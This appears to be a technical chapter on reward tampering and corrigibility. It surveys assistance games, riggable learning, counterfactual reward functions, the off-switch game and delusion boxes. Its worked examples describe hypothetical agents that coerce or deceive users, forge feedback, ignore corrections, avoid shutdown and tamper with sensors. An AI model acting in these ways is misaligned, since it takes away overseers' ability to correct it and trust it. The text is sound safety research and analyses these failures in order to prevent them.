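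Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer might be tempted to calculate a best guess at Θ∗ from the data so far and score every imagined future with that guess. This mistake produces a TI-ignoring agent. In the example, the current best guess is that rocks and diamonds are worth 0 each, so the agent expects nothing from its second move whatever it does first, and it won't accept a loss of 0.5 to visit the user. The mistake is easy to miss because the program still updates its beliefs whenever data arrives. A reviewer has to check that each imagined future is scored with the data the agent would have received in that future.

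An agent that plans correctly also prepares for more than one answer about what the user wants. In the earlier example, the agent could take a careful route past the user, with a penalty of 0.1, or a shortcut that has no penalty but crushes both diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent took the shortcut. A direct learner that considers the user equally likely to want diamonds or rocks values the careful route at 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 and the shortcut at 1.5, because after the shortcut it can benefit only if the user turns out to want rocks.

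### The information path

The diagram for direct learning has a single node for Θ∗, with arrows to every reward and to the user data Dₜ. No arrow runs from an action into Θ∗, so the path from action through reward function to reward has gone. This path remains:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

This path resembles the one that gave the TI-considering agent a reason to resist correction, but here both actions are chosen to maximize the same payoff. As in the fitness-tracker example, the agent can therefore gain only by making the data more informative, here about Θ∗.

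This conclusion depends on the three assumptions from the TI-considering design, applied to the user data instead of the implemented reward function. For example, if the agent received reward for praise itself, it would have a reason to extract praise.

The diagram still treats Θ∗ as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that can change what users want. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An agent of this kind assumes that a person has a utility function and is uncertain about which one it is. If some human values are incommensurable, there may be no such function to learn.

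### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known version of direct learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own would have the wrong goal. If it watches a person make coffee, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The paper instead defines a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Researchers also call these games assistance games.

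The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a larger batch. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. A human acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's batch by 4.1.

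Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting optimally in isolation is not always the human's best strategy. Designers should therefore expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate what they want, and a robot that treats every action as expert behaviour will misinterpret some of them.

They also show that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem, in which the robot's current beliefs about θ summarize everything relevant it has seen. Such problems are still hard to solve. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach, tested in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly.

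### Learning that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward function while also maximizing it may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each reward function R. They call the process uninfluenceable if these probabilities come only from what the history reveals about the environment μ:

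P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum is over all possible environments. The environment settles which reward function is right, or how likely each one is, and the agent can only find out about it.

A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the average reward function it expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's future beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs. An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable, but for any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that produces the same average reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This may require enlarging the set of possible environments.

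Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The banker's reward function will yield 10 and the doctor's 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If both parents will give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact about the family.
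- If the two answers are independent, with even odds each, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Neither choice of parent makes "banker" more likely, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and gets 10.

Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled, whereas an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function.

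An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate an unriggable process. In a chess example, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

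Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a gridworld with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per turn. They took the mother's answer as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. An agent that had asked nobody was scored by the average of the two reward functions, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9. It earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, when it could have earned 0.9. When only the mother would say "banker", the agent went to hear her answer before collecting the money, although it could already predict what she would say.

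A direct learner would do neither, because predicting with certainty what an honest parent will say is as good as hearing it. But not every program called a learner is one in this sense. In an online exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, one commenter argues that a programmer would have to make a special effort to build an agent with these faults. The objection in that exchange is that the definition of an answer includes the learning process, which can still be biased. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what "asking a parent" means.

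### What the agent will do for an answer

An uninfluenceable process removes the agent's reason to prefer one answer to another. The agent still has a reason to want an answer, and in the worked example this is worth up to 2.5. More generally, if the agent gives probability p to one sign pattern and 1 − p to the other, it will pay up to

5 × min(p, 1 − p),

because without the answer it acts on the likelier pattern, and it ends up 5 points worse off whenever that pattern is wrong.

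Much of the behavior this incentive produces is welcome. The agent makes detours to see the user. If corrections arrive by radio, it keeps the receiver working, which a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do. But the incentive fades as the agent becomes confident. At 99% certainty, an answer is worth only 0.05, so the agent will give up the receiver for anything worth more. Designers who want the channel to stay open after the agent becomes confident need to give it another reason to maintain the channel.

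The same incentive can lead to coercion. Suppose the user is busy, and waiting for an answer reduces the agent's reward by 1, while blocking the door and demanding one reduces it by 0.1. The agent expects 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from waiting and 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 from demanding, so it blocks the door. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of forceful interrogation. An uninfluenceable process doesn't prevent it, because the user's answer may still be sincere.

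Direct learning could in principle deter the agent from interrogating the user, because the agent maximizes the user's intended reward and users dislike interrogation. The agent will wait if it expects interrogation to reduce that reward by more than 0.9. But it can only expect this if its candidate reward functions include how the user feels about such treatment, and in the worked example they cover only rocks and diamonds. With ten times as many objects, an answer would be worth 25, so the agent would also accept greater harm to get it.

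An assistant may also hide things from the user to find out what the user wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies settings where the assistant shares the human's reward but neither side sees everything. It proves that if the human chooses whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may do best by obstructing the human's view. For example, someone who can see that one box is much fuller than another will take the fuller box, which reveals little about which contents they prefer. If the assistant hides how full the boxes are, the choice becomes informative. This incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or has a separate channel for stating preferences, which designers can provide. Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant may also withhold information from people who make more mistakes when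 they know more, and the channel doesn't remove that incentive.

### When the model of the user is wrong

All these results assume that the agent interprets user data correctly. An agent with an implemented reward function can learn from experience which actions earn reward, but a direct learner never observes Θ∗ or the rewards it produces. Everitt and colleagues point out that it therefore can't learn the likelihood from data within the model, and designers have to specify it. Designers can't work it out from human behaviour alone either, because, as *The Veto Variable* notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. Separating the two requires assumptions about people that can't be derived from the data.

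Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood by assuming that the user pursues the intended task more or less rationally. The usual formula makes an action more probable the more valuable it is to the user, while allowing for mistakes. Everitt and colleagues object that this likelihood only describes data the agent hasn't tampered with.

Suppose the agent in the worked example can forge a message from the user at a penalty of 0.1. With a correct likelihood, the forgery contains no information, so it is worth 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. But suppose one part of the program accurately predicts that the forged message will be a request for rocks, while another part treats every message as the user's own. The agent then expects to become certain that the user wants rocks and to collect three of them, for 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, which is more than the 2.5 it expects from asking honestly. The process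 has become riggable, even though the design still formally treats the reward function as a hidden quantity. If the user wants diamonds, the result is worth −3 before the forgery penalty.

A wrong likelihood can also make the agent dismiss genuine corrections. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that the user wants rocks and believes that users state their wishes correctly 80% of the time. The user asks for diamonds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants diamonds rises from 5% to

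(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

The agent collects the rocks anyway. It would not have given up any reward to hear from the user, since no answer would have changed its plan. It would collect diamonds only if it believed the user was right more than 95% of the time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case in which even a perfectly rational user can't convince a robot of what they want. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot has to infer which of two shapes the person wants. The only good next move for the wanted shape is to place a block at the side, while for the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person is simply building will treat a block at the side as twice as likely under the wanted shape as under the other. This raises its probability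 for the wanted shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below a half whenever b is below a third. A block on top would point to the wrong shape. So a robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will build it, whatever the person does.

They solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. In the class of games they study, a single action is then enough to identify the goal. Earlier work had questioned this approach because a robot might misread someone who isn't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still responds more to what people do and leaves them more control.

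### Obedience and its price

A robot is sometimes right to ignore an instruction. A self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who presses the manual-driving button by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce a trade-off between obedience and performance. It proves that, if its model is correct, a robot that acts on what it infers its owner wants does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. Unless the owner always gives the best order, the first robot does strictly better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

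The advantage can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied how many features of the available options the model included. Robots whose models lacked features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

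They also propose a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have chosen the same action from its model and that order alone. If the match is poor, the model is probably missing some features, and the robot keeps obeying. The test requires the robot to estimate preferences by picking the reward function that makes the orders most likely, ignoring the prior. Such a robot follows a first order whenever some reward function in its model would justify it, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is wrong.

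*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes errors that no amount of uncertainty about the user's preferences would fix. The off-switch game is a simple model of a person who can shut down an AI assistant. As *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) recounts, an assistant in this game never gains by avoiding shutdown if the person it serves is rational and fully informed. Carey asks what happens if the assistant's reward function contains a programming error.

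In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where the human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the assistant value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is always at least 2, so the faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, even if the human tells it to shut down. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't make up for this, and the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. The faulty assistant has the correct odds for θ and learns from the human, but every reward function it considers contains the same sign error.

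If the designers hard-code the assistant to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can ask for the safe alternative and shut down an assistant that does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the assistant can take another route that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty version takes it and the problem returns.

The trial period doesn't catch every such error either. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and, whenever it chooses between them, performs the bad one. Because the human seems to keep ordering the same action, the assistant predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

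How much this counts against direct learning depends on what designers want from a correction channel. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to judge for themselves which orders to follow, which requires a good model of the user. Carey is concerned with correction as a last resort, when operators already suspect that the model is wrong, and recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and overrides the rest of the system. The agent should also have some incentive to keep the module, even if its prior or reward function is mistaken.

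## Using the feedback a fixed default policy would have received

A direct learner pursues a reward function it never observes, so designers have to specify how users' words and actions relate to it. The counterfactual design gives the agent a more concrete target. Designers choose a default policy, a fixed way of acting that nobody has optimized for reward, such as walking to the user and waiting. The agent scores the actual states of the world with the reward function that would have been running if it had followed the default policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues call this the counterfactual reward function.

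The default policy only determines the counterfactual reward function. The agent looks for whatever behaviour earns the most under that function, and this behaviour can differ from the default policy's.

In the worked example, the starting signs are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent had walked to the user, the user would have reversed both. The agent knows this, so it scores its second move with −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, whatever it does first.

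| First move | Signs really in force (rock, diamond) | Second move | Value by the counterfactual signs | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | −1, +1 | Two diamonds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Go round the user | +1, −1 | Two diamonds | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Set both to +1 | +1, +1 | Two diamonds | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent passes the user and collects the diamonds. It would also collect them after either of the other moves, because neither changes what the user would have said under the default policy. If the user stands off the route, so that only a visit reduces the agent's reward, by 0.5, the agent stays away and still collects the diamonds, whereas the TI-ignoring agent collected rocks in that layout.

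### From wristbands to a general method

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke applied the idea to their robot that gave everyone a wristband. They made its reward for serving a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everybody for ID, rather than on whether the customer actually had one. Under that default, only adults get wristbands, so the reward depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. They proved that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

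The default policy would be a poor way to run the door, since the robot loses a point each time it asks for ID and the policy averages −1 point per customer. This doesn't matter, because the robot never has to follow the policy.

Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), is another source of the design. Armstrong and colleagues then turned it into a general method, which they introduce with the example of an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence its instructions. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions. They could also tell it to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but that message isn't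 evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

The method starts with any learning process, even a riggable one, and any default policy π₀. For each possible environment μ, it works out which complete histories h the default policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would return for them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P_original(R | h).

This probability depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent does. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over the possible environments using its current beliefs, as in the definition of an uninfluenceable process.

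Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the gridworld where a child asks its parents about a career. Under their default policy, the child walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual reward function is the one she would name. The scores below use that function.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
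| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Always the same, even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. The counterfactual agent travels farther to ask the mother. The scoring favours the counterfactual agent because the answer counted as correct is the one the default policy would have obtained. The test therefore shows that the counterfactual agent pursues the target its designers chose, but it doesn't show whether that target is a good one.

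### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues represent the design with a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of most of the world. The copies share the starting state S₁ and the intended reward function Θ∗. In the actual copy, the agent chooses actions A₁ and A₂, which affect the later states and implemented reward functions as before. In the counterfactual copy, whose nodes are marked with a tilde, the default policy supplies the actions, which lead to states S̃₂ and S̃₃ and reward functions Θ̃₂ and Θ̃₃.

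Each reward Rₜ has an arrow from the actual state Sₜ and another from the counterfactual reward function Θ̃ₜ, but none from the implemented reward function Θₜ. This removes the tampering path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. No new tampering path replaces it, because no arrow runs from the agent's actions into the counterfactual copy.

One path through the implemented reward function remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

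As in direct learning, the agent chooses both actions to maximize the same payoff, so it can gain only information along this path. It doesn't observe the counterfactual reward function Θ̃₂, but the real one, Θ₂, is evidence about it because the same user's wishes shape both. The agent therefore has a reason to make the real function more informative about the counterfactual one. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the same three assumptions as for the TI-considering agent, this is its only reason to influence the real function.

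In the career gridworld, the agent asks the mother when it needs to hear her answer directly, and the father when his answer reveals hers. In the worked example, an agent that thinks the user is equally likely to ask for rocks or diamonds would give up as much as 2.5 to find out which, the same as the direct learner. The agent has a reason to approach the user much as the default policy would, since a leading question would make the reply a worse guide to what the user would have told that policy.

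The agent could still have an incentive to use force or snoop if doing so reveals what feedback the default policy would have received. It might search the user's private messages. A direct learner could infer that users dislike this and count it as a loss. The counterfactual reward function may contain no such penalty, because a user who has only seen the default policy has had no reason to forbid searches.

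### Calculating the counterfactual reward function

At each step t, the agent in Everitt and colleagues' algorithm considers every policy π it could follow. For each one, it

1. predicts the actual course of the episode, including the states, its own actions and the changes to the implemented reward function;
2. uses Bayes' rule to infer from that course what the user wants;
3. goes back to the starting state and simulates the updates that such a user would have made under the default policy; and
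4. scores the predicted actual states with the simulated reward functions, V(π) = E[R(Sₜ₊₁; Θ̃ₜ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ)].

It repeats the sampling to get a reliable average, takes the first action of the best policy and plans again after observing the result.

These steps carry only the starting state and the user's inferred wishes from the actual world into the counterfactual one. The simulation resamples everything else, including chance events that the agent couldn't have affected, so it can give the wrong answer.

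Armstrong and colleagues' chess example illustrates the problem. Before a coin toss decides its colour, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing. The default policy is not to arrange this. If the simulation keeps the actual result of the toss, the agent is rewarded only when it wins, so it gains nothing from the arrangement. If the simulation tosses the coin again, each colour is equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the agent expects a reward of ½ whoever wins and has no reason to play well.

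The same error can make an agent dismiss a correction. The direct learner that believed users state their wishes correctly 80% of the time collected rocks after a request for diamonds, because it gave only a 17% chance to the user's wanting diamonds. Now let a counterfactual agent with the same beliefs pass the user, exactly as its default policy would. The request it hears is the request the default policy would have received, so it should be certain that the counterfactual reward function favours diamonds. The four steps instead infer a 17% chance that the user wants diamonds and then draw a new request from such a user. That request is for diamonds with probability

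0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.2 ≈ 30%,

so the agent collects the rocks.

The calculation should therefore keep the chance events that would have been the same under the default policy, including whatever made the user speak as they did. A structural causal model makes this possible by treating each variable as a fixed function of its causes and some background noise. The agent can infer the noise from what happened, change only its own actions and work out the consequences. Everitt and colleagues mention this formulation as an alternative to their sampling procedure. A reviewer can test an implementation by making the agent follow the default policy and checking that the counterfactual feedback it calculates matches the feedback it receives.

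With the calculation corrected, the agent accepts a request that the direct learner dismissed. It also inherits the user's mistakes and any flaw in the program that turns users' feedback into a reward function. For example, if the user misspoke and wanted rocks, the agent still collects diamonds, because the user would have told the default policy to collect diamonds.

### What the agent has to know

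A counterfactual agent predicts how the implemented reward function changes, and it can test its model against the changes it observes. Designers can collect the most relevant data by running the default policy in some episodes and recording what users do. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that this design avoids having to specify the likelihood by hand.

This approach requires that the causes that shape the reward function be learnable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. In the gridworld, a rule such as "the user sets the signs for diamonds whenever the agent visits" meets this condition. The condition can fail if the user loses patience with a robot that stands beside them for hours and the user starts pressing buttons at random, since data from short visits wouldn't reveal this behavior. It also fails if engineers replace the learning program halfway through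 the actual episode and the agent assumes that the new program would have processed the default policy's feedback from the beginning.

Even plentiful data doesn't settle every counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same user over the same afternoon twice, once with the agent and once with the default policy. Experiments show how groups of users respond on average, but the agent needs to know what this user would have said under the default policy, given what they actually said. Farquhar and colleagues, who treat counterfactual reward functions as a special case of their method, note that beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects they need without further assumptions. Designers can build those assumptions into a simulated environment, but with real users they have to justify them.

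Like a direct learner, the agent has little reason to check a belief that it holds confidently but wrongly. If it is 95% sure that the user would have asked for rocks, an answer is worth only 0.25 to it, so it won't give up 0.5 to visit a user who stands off the route.

### Choosing the default policy

Armstrong and colleagues' conversion works with any default policy, including a bad one. It prevents the agent from influencing which reward function it is expected to learn, but doesn't guarantee that this function is worth learning. The worked example shows how much the result depends on the choice of default policy.

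| Default policy | Counterfactual signs (rock, diamond) | What the agent does | Worth by the intended signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the user | −1, +1 | Passes the user, collects two diamonds | 2 |
| Avoid the user | +1, −1 | Passes the user, collects three rocks | −3 |
| Set both parameters to +1 | +1, +1 | Passes the user, collects all five objects | −1 |

A default policy that never meets the user never receives a correction, so the agent keeps the faulty starting reward function. The agent still passes the real user, because that is the most efficient route, and the user corrects the signs on the real computer, but the agent collects rocks anyway. In the last row, the default policy tampers with the reward function, and the agent acts on the result without having to tamper itself. Similarly, if the default policy talked the user into wanting rocks, the agent would act on the resulting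 feedback.

The default policy therefore has to give users a real chance to say what they want while influencing them as little as possible. These aims can conflict, since any conversation may change someone's mind. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues use a default policy that goes to the user and stays there. Switching the agent off, as in the envelope example, influences users even less, but they might not bother to correct a machine that isn't running.

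It also matters when the default policy would reach the user. Everitt and colleagues' algorithm scores each actual state with the counterfactual reward function from the same step. If the default policy would take ten steps to reach the user, the uncorrected function scores the states before then, so the agent has a reason to gather rocks during those steps. Armstrong and colleagues' learning process instead uses a complete history to determine the reward function, so a late correction applies to the whole episode.

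Keeping the default policy simple also lets designers try it on real users, inspect the feedback and decide whether they would trust a reward function built from it. They should fix the default independently of the policy the agent is learning. If the default changed whenever the agent's policy did, the agent's behaviour could again affect its own reward function. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the usual proofs that learning converges would also no longer apply.

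### Real corrections that the agent ignores

Suppose the agent passes the user, as the default policy would, and receives the correction in favour of diamonds. It then lifts one of the diamonds, and the user sees that it is glass and sends a second correction by radio, asking for rocks instead. Under the default policy, the agent would still be standing beside the user, nobody would have lifted a diamond, and the user would still want diamonds. The counterfactual reward function therefore still gives +1 for each diamond, and the agent collects two. Under the user's new wishes, the two diamonds are together worth −2, while three rocks would have been worth 3.

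The agent may understand the correction perfectly. It can know that the user wants rocks, and why, without having any reason to collect them.

The design excludes manipulation by leaving out every effect of the agent's actual behaviour on the user's feedback, so it can't make an exception when that behaviour gives the user a good reason to change their mind. The user's discovery that the diamonds are glass is one of those effects, so the correction that follows doesn't count. The correction would count if the user had changed their mind because a buyer for rocks telephoned, provided the buyer would also have called under the default policy.

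Using the default policy's feedback weakens online reward modelling as a defence against gaming. Suppose an agent in the boat race circled on the arrow tiles to collect reward. A user who saw this would change the reward function, but the agent receives the feedback the user would have given after watching the default policy, which leaves the boat waiting at the dock. The agent would have no reason to stop circling unless the user would have discovered the flaw some other way.

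Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is not useful when people want actual control over the agent in the actual world. For example, if a manager took away a drunk adult's wristband, the robot could keep serving that person, because under the default policy they would still have received a wristband at the door.

### When the two worlds drift apart

The actual and counterfactual worlds usually grow further apart over time. After a month, an agent in the actual world may have cleared the board, found emeralds and started a second collection. In the counterfactual world, it has spent the month beside the user. That user has never seen an emerald and may have said nothing about them, so the counterfactual reward function gives the agent no useful guidance. The user may even have given up on the agent and stopped sending updates.

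Designers can reduce this drift by restarting the default policy from the current state before each decision. The agent then uses the feedback it would receive if it followed the default policy from now on. In the glass example, the user in the restarted counterfactual world has seen the glass, so the agent collects the rocks. Farquhar and colleagues restart their baselines this way, and they attribute an earlier method's poor performance in tasks with many steps to its lack of restarts.

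Restarting the default policy also leaves in place any influence the agent has already had. If the agent accidentally steps on a parameter tile, this does little harm, because the restarted policy walks to the user, who resets the signs. But if the agent's earlier behaviour changed the user's tastes, the restarted policy begins with the changed user, and nobody in the counterfactual world will reverse the change.

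The agent might also foresee the restart. Suppose that before lifting the diamond, it can give up 0.5 reward to hide that the diamond is glass. If it doesn't, it expects the restarted default to favour rocks, and collecting three rocks is worth −3 by its present counterfactual function. If it hides the glass, it will collect the diamonds and get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that takes its later change of objective into account therefore deceives the user, for the same reason that a TI-considering agent avoids correction. Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its present counterfactual function will govern all its later choices. It then expects 2 from lifting the diamond openly and 1.5 from hiding the glass, so it lifts the diamond openly.

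Restarts add to an already large amount of computation. For each policy, the agent has to predict the actual course of events, infer the user's wishes from it and then simulate a second world, usually many times. Armstrong and colleagues' formula saves some of this work by letting the agent calculate the counterfactual reward functions once for each environment and reuse them for every policy. With restarts, the agent has to recalculate them from each new state. A well-chosen default policy can also make simulation unnecessary. In the career gridworld, the default of walking to the mother amounts to the rule "use the answer the mother would give".

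Farquhar and colleagues found that simulating a default policy added less than 15% to training time in a small model of content recommendation. That model dealt with users' preferences, not reward functions, and the researchers already had a complete simulator. The calculation would be much harder for an agent that had to learn a model of real people.

### Giving users back control

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a different design, the causal counterfactual, for cases where a real event should control the agent. Staff at their concert check 1% of customers at random and correct any wrong wristbands. Drinks now affect the robot's reward only if it serves them to customers whom staff have checked. It gains a point for serving one with valid ID and loses a point for serving one without.

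The robot usually can't tell whom the staff have checked. But if a customer at the bar has a wristband, any check must have found valid ID, or the staff would have taken the wristband away. The robot therefore gains on average by serving customers with wristbands, and it loses by serving those without, since any check on them must have found no valid ID. Its choices at the bar thus depend on the real wristbands. At the door, it gains nothing by giving a teenager a wristband, because staff would remove it in the cases that affect the robot's reward.

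This needs a check that the agent can't influence and can never rule out. If the robot could tell that nobody had checked a customer, it would have no incentive to serve them. A similar design for reward functions would need occasional independent checks of what users want, and any resulting correction would have to reach the agent's reward function whatever the agent did.

Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the process that turns feedback into a reward function. The agent scores its plans with the current process's output and plans as if that process will never change, so it gains nothing by preventing a replacement. If users find that the agent is ignoring their corrections, they can install a process that always returns the reward function currently on the real computer. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent and, in the glass example, would collect the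 rocks.

The solution depends on users noticing the problem in time, and the agent has no more reason to help them, or to keep intruders out, than any other TI-ignoring agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it at run time, and this also applies to the combined system. The agent doesn't rig the process, but only because its plans leave out the possibility of a replacement.

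## Protecting what the reward function sees

The diagrams so far have an arrow straight from the state of the world to the reward. A real reward function receives only an observation of that state, such as a camera image, so an agent that gains nothing by changing the function may still gain by changing the image.

Everitt and colleagues model this with two more variables at each step. Oₜ is the observation, and the sensor relation, written here as Ωₜ, determines which observation each state of the world produces. A clear lens and a lens with a photograph taped over it give two different values of Ωₜ. The reward is now R(Oₜ; Θₜ), and the tampering path is

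A₁ → Ω₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Current-reward optimization scores the future with today's reward function (Θ₁) instead of the later one (Θ₂), which leaves the path through the function's inputs unchanged. Designers can't easily do the same with the sensor relation. A reward function is a program, so an agent can run today's version on any imagined string of bits. The sensor relation, however, takes a state of the world as its input, and a real camera can't record an imagined state.

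### A camera in the worked example

To test designs against input tampering, we can add a camera that covers four tiles to the worked example. The signs are now correct from the start, +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, and nothing can change them. After the second move, the reward function counts the objects that the camera shows in the goal area. For its first move, the agent can leave the lens clear or give up 0.5 to tape pictures of diamonds over all four tiles.

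With a clear lens, the agent scores 2 by collecting the two diamonds. With the pictures over the lens, it scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 without collecting any, so the standard agent covers the lens. The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents do the same, because the current reward function also gives 4 points for the false image. A counterfactual agent would too if its reward function used this camera.

In the earlier gridworld with taped pictures, an agent that shared its camera with the reward function had reason to learn the way to the goal area before covering the lens. Suppose the pictures count only in the goal area. An agent that relies on the covered camera to find its way gets there only half the time, but it can learn the way beforehand by giving up 0.3 reward.

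| Plan | One shared camera | Separate camera for the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lens clear | 2 | 2 |
| Cover the lens at once | 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Learn the way, then cover the lens | 4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 | 3.2 |

Sharing the camera between the agent and the reward function therefore protects best in tasks where the agent needs fresh information until the end. Designers lose this protection if they give the reward function a separate camera as an independent check on the agent.

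### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalizes the problem with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The world produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. At first d changes nothing, but the agent chooses a new d as part of each action.

They considered four idealized agents. The first maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let r be the average reward it expects from honest work and p its probability that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least p per step, while honest work is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent starts using the box no later than when

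p > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 and 91% if it earns 0.9. Rewarding honest work more therefore only delays the switch until the agent has explored enough to be more confident about the box.

The second agent, whose goal is defined by its observations and loses half its value with each step of delay, needs even less confidence to use the box. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the box can display success in one, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%. The third agent, rewarded for predicting its observations, sets the box to produce something predictable. Only the fourth, rewarded for learning about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from images it wrote itself. Rewarding learning is little help, however, to designers who want a particular task done.

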